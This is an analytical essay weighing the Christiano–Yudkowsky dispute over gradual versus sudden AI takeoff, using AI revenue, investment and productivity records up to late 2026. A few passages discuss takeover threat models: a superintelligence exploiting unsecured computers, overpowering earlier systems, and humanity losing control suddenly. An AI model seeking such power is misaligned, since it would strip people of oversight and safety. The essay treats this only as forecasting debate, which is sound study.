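Christiano was not sure that revenue was the best measure of AI's impact. He called it very sensitive to unimportant accounting questions, such as whether transactions happen within a firm or between firms. A search company that uses its own model to improve its results makes no sale. If a start-up pays a developer to use its model, and the developer rents computers from a third company, the same work produces several sales. He suggested that cost might be more robust, especially if large technology companies reinvest most of what AI produces.

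Because the formula uses orders of magnitude, an accounting error would have to be tenfold or more to change the result much. If the true figure is $200 billion instead of $100 billion, the factor rises from 3 to about 3.5. If it is $50 billion, the factor falls to about 2.6.

Switching from revenue to cost is a bigger change, because investors can spend heavily on AI before customers do. In a boom, cost partly measures what people hope AI will earn. In 2021, an investment boom alone would have impressed Yudkowsky less than real earnings. Revenue is therefore the better test of his view, although it misses any value customers get beyond what they pay.

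The choice of systems matters more than either. Christiano counted "general and giant deep learning systems", meaning very large neural networks that can do many kinds of work. If he had counted all software that anyone calls AI, such as the programs that rank search results, the industry would have passed $1 billion long before 2023. That revenue does little to settle the dispute, since neither side doubted that narrow programs could be profitable. One of his critics made this point by saying that pocket calculators also automate real human cognitive work.

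*Foom & Doom 1*, a later post defending sudden takeoff, uses a stricter definition of AGI that excludes language models. It gives the example that they can't found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If only systems that can do such things count, AI revenue is still zero and the test has not begun.

Christiano defended his category by saying that gradualists in AI safety had been talking about such systems, and that many people on both sides would accept them as general intelligences and the closest thing to transformative AI. When pressed, he suggested defining the category more precisely as systems that benefit strongly from scale, so that doubling their computing power more than doubles their economic value. He thought current systems were much more general than earlier ones and gained much more from scale, but admitted that this was open to debate.

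Christiano's criterion is useful because an observer can apply it without first deciding what real intelligence is. It also closely matches the gradualist view, which needs systems to keep becoming more valuable as developers invest in them. But it isn't neutral, because someone who thinks the decisive system will use a different method has no reason to accept that today's large models are early versions of it.

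### Why the evidence can favour only one side before a jump

Every row of the tables favours the gradualist view, and a test that can only help one side seems rigged. Christiano raised this objection himself.

He answered it with two imaginary forecasters. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1. Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. As long as the world goes on, Bob's view becomes steadily less likely compared with Alice's, and no evidence before the end can favor him. Bob gave the world only a 50% chance of reaching time 1/2, so by then the odds have moved towards Alice by a factor of 2. By time 2/3 the factor is 3.

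The comparison is fair to Bob because a smaller chance of complete vindication balances his large chance of losing a little trust. Suppose an onlooker starts out trusting Alice and Bob equally. The onlooker should expect a 25% chance that the world ends before time 1/2, since Bob has a 50% chance of being right and, if he is, the end has a 50% chance of falling in the first half. If the world does end then, Alice is certainly wrong, and trust in Bob rises to 100%. If it doesn't, which has a 75% chance, trust in Bob falls to 1/3. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50%. This equals the onlooker's initial trust in Bob, so neither forecaster has an advantage before the test starts.

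The revenue test has the same structure. The discontinuity view said a jump could come at any time, so it would slowly lose credibility as time passed without one. A leap from a $1 billion industry to overwhelming power within a few weeks would have immediately refuted the gradualist forecast that general AI earns tens of trillions of dollars first. The practical problem that spoiled the bets of 2021 also applies here, because after such a leap nobody may be left to record that Bob was right.

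Advocates of a sudden takeoff therefore can't fairly complain that the years before a jump never help them, nor can they treat those years as neutral. Someone who has long said that the jump might come at any moment, at any level of revenue, loses a little credibility each time AI becomes more valuable without a jump.

### How much a factor of two should matter

Christiano's main complaint was that his opponents were "not owning the predictions of their view" and would not acknowledge the growth of AI as evidence. Yudkowsky in particular had frustrated him. Christiano accepted that the growth was consistent with a fast takeoff. But as far as he could tell, the fast-takeoff view practically amounted to "anything goes" until right at the end, while the gradualist view basically implied what people were seeing.

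Some of his readers agreed. One wrote that Yudkowsky and MIRI used to emphasise a takeoff before narrow AI had changed the world much, and that Yudkowsky had never admitted moving towards Christiano. Another thought Yudkowsky had moved, by becoming less certain about how much money weak AI could make, but had never claimed to be very certain. Yudkowsky's earlier statements support a mild form of the charge. He had expected language models to be of limited use because of his theory of intelligence, so their success should count as some evidence against that theory.

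The dispute then turned to how much the evidence should have counted. Christiano had offered a second estimate, separate from the revenue formula. He thought that if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world, people would be extremely likely to see them doing real cognitive work first, with revenue and investment rising very quickly. If they were not, he put the chance of seeing this at 25%, which he called generous. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. He said he had raised his probability that scaling up deep learning would lead to transformation soon from 25% to 50%.

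He described this as an update of about a factor of 2, which is true of the probability, but the odds tripled from 1:3 to 1:1. The update was also about a different hypothesis from the one in the revenue test, namely that scaling up deep learning will soon transform the world. Someone could believe this and still expect the transformation to be a sudden jump, so evidence for it is evidence for a gradual takeoff only to the extent that the two are correlated.

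The commenter who had described the two kinds of thinking did not dispute Christiano's numbers, but asked why they should matter so much. A likelihood ratio of 4 is two bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. Yudkowsky could accept both bits and still think a fast takeoff was by far the most likely outcome, and from the outside he would look like someone who had ignored them. The commenter thought Christiano could reasonably call Yudkowsky's starting view overconfident, and had some sympathy for that criticism. But given that starting view, he thought it was false to say that Yudkowsky had failed to respond to the evidence.

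Christiano answered that two bits is a lot in a subject like this one. In his experience, a factor of two is about as much evidence as people usually get between realistic alternatives in messy areas. Ten such factors would move someone from 99.9% to 50%, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and the odds start at 999 to 1, so a couple of them every few years is too much evidence to ignore. He thought that putting 99.9% on things and waiting for ten bits to arrive together doesn't work in practice.

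Christiano also accused Yudkowsky of a double standard. Yudkowsky had scorned people who gave only a 50% chance that governments would respond to covid as badly as they did. Someone who gives 50% to an event that happens scores a factor of two worse than someone who was certain of it. Christiano thought it was reasonable, if annoying, to hold that against people, but he wanted the same rule to apply to forecasts about AI.

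The commenter was right about what a believer should think now, because someone who was 99% sure of a jump is still 96% sure after a factor of 4 update against it. Christiano was right that the believer should still acknowledge the loss. If people record each small loss, an observer can tell after ten years whether the losses have added up. Advocates who dismiss each one as too small to mention may not notice when their theory has lost a great deal of support.

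A weakness of Christiano's argument about ten factors of two is that the factors can be multiplied together only if each one adds new information. Growth in AI revenue, growth in investment and chatbots doing office work are largely the same evidence. Multiplying the factor of 3 for reaching $100 billion by the factor of 4 for automating cognitive work would count much of the same success twice.

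Revenue alone will take a long time to supply ten doublings. Under Christiano's original range, a believer who started at 99% would still be at 94% when AI revenue reached $1 trillion, and would not fall to 50% until it reached about $8.7 trillion. So other evidence matters too, especially whether general AI is improving at the kinds of thinking its critics say it lacks. Christiano wanted defenders of the divide between weak and strong thinking to describe tasks that language models could not do. He had seen only vague discussion of the divide, and he suspected that people could keep saying "it's not real strong cognition" about each new achievement until the very end.

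## 2023 to 2025: the reply that the theory applies only past a threshold

Under Christiano's scoring rule, every rise in AI revenue counts slightly against the discontinuity view. Several people who take a sudden jump seriously replied that the view can't be tested yet, because it is about what happens after AI crosses a threshold, and today's products have not crossed it. This reply can be sound, since the years in which a dam holds don't test a warning about what will happen if it collapses. It can also protect a theory from every possible observation, so its value depends on what each author committed to.

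### The half-life of tritium

Steven Byrnes, the critic who had brought up the translation industry, made the purest version of the argument in 2023. He is an AI safety researcher who expects the most powerful AI to learn much as the human brain does. He thought a fast takeoff was probable, meaning that AGI would transform everything less than two years after people widely understood how it could work. He also thought that language models were not early versions of AGI and that nobody had built one yet, so in his view Christiano was asking him to forecast sales of an unrelated kind of software.

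Byrnes compared this to asking what the law of conservation of energy implies about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A physicist can use the law to calculate the total energy of the decay products, but not how long the decay takes. The law implies nothing about the half-life, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a vague forecast, spread evenly over every order of magnitude from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and to fault it for being vague. A physicist who wants the half-life uses other beliefs about nuclear physics. Byrnes would likewise forecast the revenue of language models from beliefs about their abilities and the size of their markets, and a bad forecast would count against those beliefs, not against fast takeoff.

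But evidence can still shift the odds against a theory that makes no prediction about it, if a rival theory predicted it. Suppose a rival to the conservation of energy correctly implied that tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years. Measuring the half-life would favour the rival, even though the measurement wouldn't contradict conservation of energy. No such rival exists in physics, but the discontinuity view does have one, because the gradualist view requires AI to become very useful before takeoff. Byrnes has to say how likely he thought a useful AI industry was on other grounds before anyone can work out how far the odds should move.

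His argument about translation answers this by treating a $1 billion industry as obvious in advance. Suppose someone who expected a jump would have given such an industry a 95% chance anyway. Its arrival then shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.05. The tritium analogy can't show by itself that the shift is this small, so the reply also needs the claim that everyone expected such an industry. That claim is easy to make about $1 billion, but it gets weaker as the industry grows, and at $1 trillion it would require some evidence that people expected it.

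Byrnes did accept that everyone who hadn't expected language models' abilities, himself included, was obliged to change their mind. Having done that, he saw nothing more to learn from revenue of $1 billion in an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year, and was mostly surprised that the figure was so low. Christiano cared about the figure because it roughly indicated how much work the models could do and how many kinds. Revenue is also a useful check on impressive demonstrations, since customers tend to stop paying for a system that works only in its makers' demonstrations.

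### Weak and strong thinking

Anyone who says the theory doesn't apply yet needs a reason why today's AI falls outside it. The commenter who had divided thinking into two kinds offered one. On this account, weak thinking can do a lot of valuable work but never grows into general intelligence, while strong thinking does. Customers pay for both kinds, so an observer should look for signs of strong thinking in what a language model produces, not in revenue or investment. Someone who believes in the divide can therefore be surprised by how much money weak thinking earns and still have no reason to doubt the divide.

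The commenter didn't list the signs, though. Christiano said that believers in the divide had generally been surprised by language models and had made concrete forecasts that turned out wrong, so every increase in revenue should make them doubt it a little more. He wasn't confident about where such a divide might lie. In 2023 it wasn't obvious to him whether the models would learn to fix difficult bugs, prepare the diagrams for a research paper or propose plausible designs for new AI systems.

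Byrnes came closer to a definition of AGI, which he thought was less about knowing how to do many things than about being able to work out things one doesn't know. He said language models are very good at recombining ideas that people had already put into the training data. They are much worse at inventing a useful new concept, or noticing and resolving a conflict between two beliefs, and then keeping the result to build on. He thought they could do this a little, but would soon go badly wrong if they kept repeating the process. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, and Byrnes expected the jump to come from a system that could improve its understanding of the world in a similarly stable loop.

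An observer could check whether a system has passed this threshold by leaving it to work alone and seeing whether its understanding keeps growing or deteriorates. Byrnes also forecast that, before the threshold, systems based on language models would level off at a point where they mainly assist skilled people and don't replace them. He admitted he could be wrong, but he chose not to publish his reasons for thinking that the design of these models limits them, so readers could not judge how much confidence the forecast deserved.

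### Christiano's rejoinder

Christiano accepted that Byrnes could hold any view about AGI, as long as he didn't draw conclusions from it about how sudden takeoff would be. A claim about takeoff speed compares the world before AGI with the world after it. If other systems transform the world first, takeoff was slow whatever AGI does later, and people trying to reduce the danger should care much less about AGI as Byrnes defines it. So anyone who expects AGI to cause a fast takeoff must also expect earlier systems to stop short of transforming the world. Christiano suggested $10 trillion a year as the rough limit.

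This defeats the tritium analogy, because a sudden takeoff involves a comparison between two periods, unlike the conservation of energy. Byrnes replied "Fair enough!" and accepted the commitment. He expected that AI would not match the agricultural or industrial revolution until it became importantly different from language models, though he thought there was little evidence either way so far.

Byrnes also suggested that AI before AGI might become at most about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then level off. He put the internet's economic impact above $10 trillion, a figure Christiano doubted. With a ceiling that high, AI could become one of the largest industries in history without counting against the theory. Christiano wanted to know how likely Byrnes thought each possible ceiling was. Byrnes spent considerable time on the question over the following week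 but published no figures.

Byrnes also asked why anyone concerned with safety should care whether takeoff is slow, and he could think of two reasons. Early failures might resemble the later, catastrophic ones enough for people to learn from them, or the world might change so much before AGI that plans made today would be useless. He thought language models could become as important as the internet without either happening. He was right that the size of an industry doesn't show whether people can learn from its accidents.

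Christiano's rejoinder also assumes that AGI matters less once weaker AI has transformed the world. One reason he has given is that weaker, well-behaved AI could use up the "free energy", meaning the unexploited opportunities, such as unsecured computers, that a dangerous AI might use to gain power. Byrnes answers in *Foom & Doom 1* that these opportunities depend on how capable the AI is. AI of middling ability might spread across the world for five years and find nothing left to exploit, but a superintelligence could still find plenty and outbid or crush everything that came before. If he is right, people could still lose control suddenly in a world that AI had already made rich. The rejoinder therefore shows that a large early impact would refute a sudden takeoff as the two sides defined it, but not that it would make people safe.

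### A shortage of time, or AI that does research

Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky expected early AI to change little only because AGI would arrive before the changes had time to happen. This reading doesn't require a divide between weak and strong thinking. The date AGI arrives is a much better test of it than AI revenue. In 2023, Kokotajlo thought the most likely course of events led to strongly superhuman AI by the middle of 2027, though he added that regulation and practical obstacles would probably delay things a bit.

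Yudkowsky had not given a date for AGI, but Kokotajlo inferred from his conduct and some of his public remarks that he expected it soon. Christiano wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky differed much on dates. In 2010 Christiano had put the chance of transformative AI by 2023 at about 5%, and in 2018 at about 2%. He also pointed out that expecting early AI to have little impact could be a reason to expect AGI later, which would remove the shortage of time, because useful products attract investment and eventually speed up research.

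Another defender of the theory, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that people had expected sudden change only once AI became good enough to do AI research and improve itself. He was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been before that point. But he thought most of the old debate had been about something else, and he knew of nobody who had made particularly strong predictions about the earlier period.

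The leading texts support the reply about the threshold, since Yudkowsky's 2008 posts and Bostrom's crossover, as *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, both put it near where the reply does. But the record doesn't support the reply about the predictions, because Yudkowsky also made forecasts about AI below the threshold. In 2021 he came close to ruling out trillions of dollars in AI revenue before the end, and he thought GPT-3 had few uses because its understanding was shallow. A defender can't postpone judgment on these forecasts by pointing out that the threshold lies ahead.

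A threshold defined by AI's ability to do AI research is also hard to locate, because AI takes over research gradually. One critic replied that AI was already doing some of it, and that he couldn't imagine a magical difference between automating 99.99% of his work and automating all of it. The defender agreed that it was all a matter of degree. If people still do 1% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most 100 times faster, and if they do 0.01%, the limit is 10,000 times. Very large speedups are therefore possible before research is fully automated.

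He was more willing than most to say what would prove him wrong. He offered to bet at 2 to 1 against Christiano's main forecasts, including a four-year doubling of world output before any one-year doubling, because developers were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value. He would be surprised, though not very, if the world economy doubled at all before growth became much faster.

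### A new kind of AI

Byrnes developed his version at length in *Foom & Doom 1*, published on 23 June 2025. He expected that language models would never become superintelligent, whatever their developers added, and that somebody would eventually discover a different kind of learning algorithm that could. He still believed most of the old story, in which a small team builds a system that leaps past humanity. He estimated that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance thought language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence, and many of them treated the old story as extremely unlikely or already refuted.

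Byrnes takes the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and, on his view, uses more or less one learning method for vision, language and science. The design of the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. He infers that the core of intelligence is fairly simple, and that language model developers are making up for the lack of it with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. He guesses that the new algorithm could learn to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card.

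Takeoff speed then depends on how much research separates superintelligence from a version that seems irrelevant. Byrnes guesses 0 to 30 person-years, while *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, has millions. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also Byrnes's upper estimate for how long this stage would take. At the lower end, a single training run might complete this stage, perhaps within a week.

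He expects so little warning because the new systems would learn differently from language models. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early but, in his view, can't get past what humans already know. The new kind would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it. Until the new kind could do things that language models can't, it would attract little money or attention. Its developers wouldn't need early sales to pay for computers, and an engineer's time would be better spent improving the system than turning it into a product.

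AI could therefore be a vast business while the dangerous kind earned almost nothing. Byrnes expected that just before superintelligence, language models would be better, cheaper and far more widespread, and people would take them for granted. He thought an early version of the new AI might make money in robotics, but he ruled out anything like the upheaval Christiano predicted, including the four-year doubling.

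On this account the jump doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Bostrom described the speed of progress as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Forecasters who expect language models to take off within months think that resistance will rise but effort will rise faster. Byrnes thinks resistance will be low once somebody finds the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort will be enough. He believes Yudkowsky overemphasizes AI that does AI research, because a system good enough to do that research would already have the general ability that matters. An observer who tracked only how much AI research AI was doing could therefore miss that the jump was approaching.

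A gradualist would object that the advantages Byrnes mentions, such as speed, size and ease of copying, could make up for a worse algorithm and produce useful systems earlier. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck, something that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one, but that doesn't show that none exists, especially for an algorithm nobody has discovered.

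He also conceded that very profitable technologies rarely wait years for a sudden breakthrough, though he listed exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He drew another comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had solved despite a $1 million prize but which might still have a short proof. He doubted that language models would find the new algorithm by themselves, because he expected them to remain everyday research aids, like search engines.

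Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post by giving a chance of about 3% to a narrow version of the old story. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thought events had provided evidence against this story but had not refuted it. The story implied almost nothing about earlier investment or economic impact, though Yudkowsky, at least, had expected little impact. The more gradual view predicted the massive investment that occurred. Greenblatt estimated that the evidence shifted the odds against the old story by about 2 to 1.

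A shift of that size takes someone from 50% to 33%, or from 90% to 82%, and Greenblatt agreed that it would make little difference to someone who had been very confident. Christiano's revenue rule gives a shift of about the same size for an industry of $10 billion. Both figures come from the same boom, so multiplying them would count it twice. The evidence is weaker against Byrnes, who allows up to two years for the jump and expects language models to become a large industry beforehand.

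Greenblatt thought that people in AI safety somewhat underrated sudden changes of method. He put the chance of a leap equal to at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10% before AI could fully automate AI research, and at about 20% at any time before extremely capable superintelligence. His expectation of a more gradual takeoff didn't depend much on language models reaching those levels of ability. He based it more on the general pattern that people get a bad version of a technology before a good one, and on his view that developers will first reach each level of ability by using a great deal of computing power.

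Another commenter on the post pointed out that AI's usefulness could jump even if its abilities improved smoothly. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a fifth as long as doing it. An AI whose work people still have to check can save them at most 80% of their time, however good it gets. Once they trust it enough to stop checking, they save the remaining 20% almost at once. People could easily mistake this sudden economic change for AI crossing an intelligence threshold.

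### The 2025 book

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares instead treated the speed of takeoff as a side issue. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. In the online supplement, they call rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but say their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Thresholds matter to them mainly as a reason to act soon.

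They don't deny that progress has looked gradual, and they mention METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete and has found a roughly exponential trend over several years. They answer with Yudkowsky's old comparison to a nuclear chain reaction and with an example of bacteria that double every hour, stay invisible for a day or two and then cover the dish within hours. The bacteria never cross a threshold, so the example only illustrates why people might react too late to steady growth. That is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't support the discontinuity view.

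Yudkowsky and Soares cite brains as evidence for a real threshold. Human brains evolved gradually, and they differ anatomically from chimpanzee brains mainly in being three or four times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI might need only a similar increase, or might need a new design and a decade of research. Their own figures for OpenAI's models suggest that size alone isn't enough. By an unofficial estimate, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That equals five successive fourfold increases, and no takeoff followed.

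They conclude that nobody can look at a modern AI and tell how far it is from the threshold. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another page of the supplement, they describe their predictions as "about endpoints, not pathways". Danger might come within six months if today's systems can do AI research decently when they think for a very long time. Or the field might stall for six years until someone has a critical insight, which might take another six years to mature.

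A review in Lawfare listed three questions that the book doesn't settle, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. This omission matters because, as another critic observed, the book's pessimism requires assuming either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's or that the changes that come first won't affect the outcome. The first assumption is the old forecast that AI would have little impact before takeoff. The second is a separate claim about whether weaker AI could help people survive, and AI's revenue is little evidence for or against it.

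One reader replied in 2025 that both assumptions had become more plausible, because language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without having much larger economic effects. This is a reasonable argument, but anyone who says the theory applies only past the threshold can't consistently make it, because small economic effects before the threshold can support the theory only if large ones would count against it.

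### When a theory can wait

Postponing the test is legitimate if the author stated the threshold before the evidence arrived, if people who reject the theory can still recognise when it has been crossed, and if the author specified how much earlier impact would count against the theory. The third condition is needed because of Christiano's rejoinder. Someone who claims only that events will move quickly after the threshold doesn't have to meet it, but has abandoned the discontinuity view's claim that the AI just before the jump has far less effect than the AI just after it.

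A commenter in the 2023 discussion proposed a threshold specific enough to test. He imagined a language model that could read the neuroscience literature, extract the brain's useful tricks and build them into itself, so that it improved out of control within days. He had bet that GPT-5 would be the model to do this, though he said it might happen sooner or later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and no such runaway improvement followed, so he publicly lost a little credibility.

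| Version of the reply | Threshold stated beforehand | Recognisable from outside | Earlier impact that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Yes: a new learning algorithm that keeps working things out unaided | Partly | Language models transform the world much more than the internet did, or world output doubles over four years |
| Habryka (apparently) | Yes: AI that does AI research and improves itself | Partly, since it comes by degrees | World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one |
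| Kokotajlo's reading of Yudkowsky | Yes: AGI, expected soon | Partly: the calendar is easy to check, but Yudkowsky gave no date | None; only the passing of time counts |
| Weak and strong thinking | Only in general terms | No, without a list of signs | A limit exists, but nobody has given a firm figure |
| Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 | No: many candidates | No, by their own account | None |

Byrnes has the strongest case for saying that the test has not yet started. He excluded language models in 2023, when they earned about $1 billion a year, and he has said what they will never do, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. If a language model did that, he couldn't reasonably say that the test had yet to start. His case is weaker on what counts as a language model. In 2023 he expected future systems to combine language models with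 other components, and he and his critics might disagree about whether such a hybrid qualified. In 2025 he was stricter, ruling out superintelligence from language models even with further training by trial and error and extra software around them.

The version that puts the threshold at AI research has the longest history, and its proponent offered to bet on it. But he accepted world output as the measure, which may not move until very late, so the theory could be wrong for years before the bet showed it. He could provide an earlier test by stating the share of AI research done by AI above which he would expect the jump to have started.

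The distinction between weak and strong thinking can't justify a postponement until somebody says which achievements would be signs of the strong kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares meet none of the conditions. This doesn't weaken their main thesis, which isn't about takeoff speed, but it means they can't cite the economic record in support of a sudden jump. Yudkowsky's older forecasts, such as his 2008 upper bound for the threshold and his 2021 remarks about revenue, were easier to test. He made them before the evidence came in, and he didn't retract them by leaving pathways out of the book.

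## By late 2026: the economic record against what each side expected

Both sides made forecasts about the years before AI reaches the discontinuity view's threshold. We can check those forecasts against the record up to early December 2026, even though a defender of that view can say that AI has not reached the threshold. The record covers three things that people often confuse: what customers pay for AI, what companies invest in it, and how much more its users produce. Revenue and investment have risen enormously, while the effect on production is much harder to find.

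### What customers pay

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026 in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects annual revenue by scaling up revenue from a short period, often a month. The run rate rose by $10 billion during October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), and 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year.

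OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own expectations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the number. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as revenue from active subscriptions plus a projection of a year's usage based on recent data.

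The two run rates add up to $131 billion, but Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through partners, and OpenAI does not. In September, news outlets widely reported $70 billion for OpenAI. AI stocks fell the next month on a report that the real figure was much lower (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Axios explained in October that the $70 billion counted partner sales in Anthropic's way. That method brings the two companies' total to about $151 billion.

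Actual third-quarter sales give a lower figure. Anthropic told investors that it took in $16.8 billion that quarter and made a profit on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The Next Web put OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at $10 billion. Four quarters at that combined level would bring in $107 billion. The two companies' annualized revenue is therefore between $107 billion and $151 billion, not counting Google or any other company.

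Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that the US AI sector took in perhaps $100 billion from end users in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI alone had a combined run rate of $30.5 billion that December, a narrower count that is closer to the large general systems Christiano had in mind. Morningstar also judges that revenue amply covers the cost of running the models, though not the cost of developing new ones, so investors are not simply subsidizing the running cost for customers.

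The revenue growth surprised even people who follow AI closely. In December 2024 Cotra predicted that the three companies would reach $17 billion by December 2025, a little over half the actual figure. For December 2026 her median forecast was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $110 billion a month early, even without counting xAI.

In May 2026 a sceptic in an online debate pointed out that Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Another 300-fold rise would take it to $9 trillion in 2029, and one more would take it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times the world's present output. Growth has to slow long before it reaches that level. His opponent agreed that nobody should extrapolate blindly, but argued that language models earning $10 trillion while still improving would be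 a strong sign of AGI or something close to it.

Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%, in October, which is consistent with very different futures. If it keeps rising by $10 billion a month, it will take more than seven years to reach $1 trillion, but if it keeps rising by 14% a month, it will take about 19 months. Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's two flat months show that this can happen quickly.

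### What companies invest

Investment is several times larger than revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of this spending is for AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes reports that the company expects $451.6 billion of this to fall due by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year, which is well above its present run rate. These contracts depend on future customers, so they are evidence of the demand Anthropic expects rather than of AI's present usefulness. They also overlap with the spending plans of the large technology companies, because cloud providers build data centres partly to serve customers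 like Anthropic.

One of Christiano's riskier forecasts from 2021 was that competitors would erode the high markup of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported that Nvidia had quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year before, and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of sales. Nvidia has kept its high markup, and the forecast has failed so far, although it was about competition between chipmakers and has little to do with takeoff.

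### AI in the growth figures

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's report on the government's revised estimate. That is growth of about 1.1% over the three months. Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment that the AI build-out had stimulated.

Building data centres raises output whether or not anyone uses them productively, as building hotels would, so it doesn't test the gradualist prediction that AI will do a growing share of the economy's work. If AI did, output per hour of human work should rise faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

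According to Morningstar, American productivity grew by 1.0% a year from 2010 to 2019 and by 1.9% a year from 2020 to 2025. Most of the improvement came before AI was in mass use, so AI did not cause most of it. Morningstar's analysts suspect that a shortage of workers led companies to invest in labour-saving equipment. The latest figure, 2.1%, is barely above the 2020–2025 average.

Economists also disagree about how much the building boom has added to growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up its spending and subtract its imports. If an American company buys $10 billion of foreign servers, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion and GDP doesn't change. Economists at Goldman Sachs argued that imports had cancelled out all of AI investment's contribution to American growth in 2025.

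Morningstar's analysts put the contribution at 0.4 percentage points. They argue that the estimate of zero leaves out data-centre buildings, electrical and other non-computer equipment, and spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. They would raise their figure to 0.6 points because they think official statistics undercount computer equipment. Morningstar's estimate seems more complete, but central bankers may respond to a boom by keeping interest rates higher, which would hold back growth elsewhere.

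The difference between zero and 0.6 points hardly matters to the dispute about takeoff, because Christiano's four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year. Both estimates also measure demand for AI equipment, and Yudkowsky said in 2021 that an investment boom alone would not impress him much.

### What users produce

More than a billion people use AI, so lack of access can't explain why productivity figures show so little effect from it. Two studies of programmers published in 2026 suggest a better explanation.

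*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes later undone did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of acceptable code, at least where managers insist on it, though developers can also raise the number of pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

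As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A calculation shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the time it used to. The same people can then release 1.3 times as many programs. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could release only 1.56 times as many until AI also took over the other 64%.

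This supports the first half of Yudkowsky's 2021 argument about output, that products pass through many stages and improving one leaves the others to limit production. It doesn't support the second half, about regulators, because the bottleneck appeared even though nobody needs a licence to release an app.

The same calculation can explain a late jump in economic effect without any jump in ability. As AI takes over the remaining stages, each improvement raises output more than the last. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold raises output about fivefold, while speeding up all of it tenfold raises output tenfold. An economist tracking software releases would see little change for years and then a large increase.

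Revenue can overstate or understate the value to users. Customers may pay for code that never reaches users. They may also get far more than they pay for, since the price of a language model's answer at a given level of quality has fallen by orders of magnitude in a few years, as Morningstar notes. Revenue is still the best of the three measures for scoring old forecasts, mainly because the forecasters used it.

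### The marks both sides set

| Mark | What the two men had said | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A $100 billion AI industry before AGI | Christiano expected it; Yudkowsky allowed for one in AI companions by 2031 | Reached, but by general models |
| More than $50 billion spent on one AGI project | Yudkowsky would count it weakly for Christiano | Reached, if all of OpenAI is one project |
| AI revenue in the trillions | Christiano expected it; Yudkowsky came close to ruling it out | About an eighth of the way to the first trillion |
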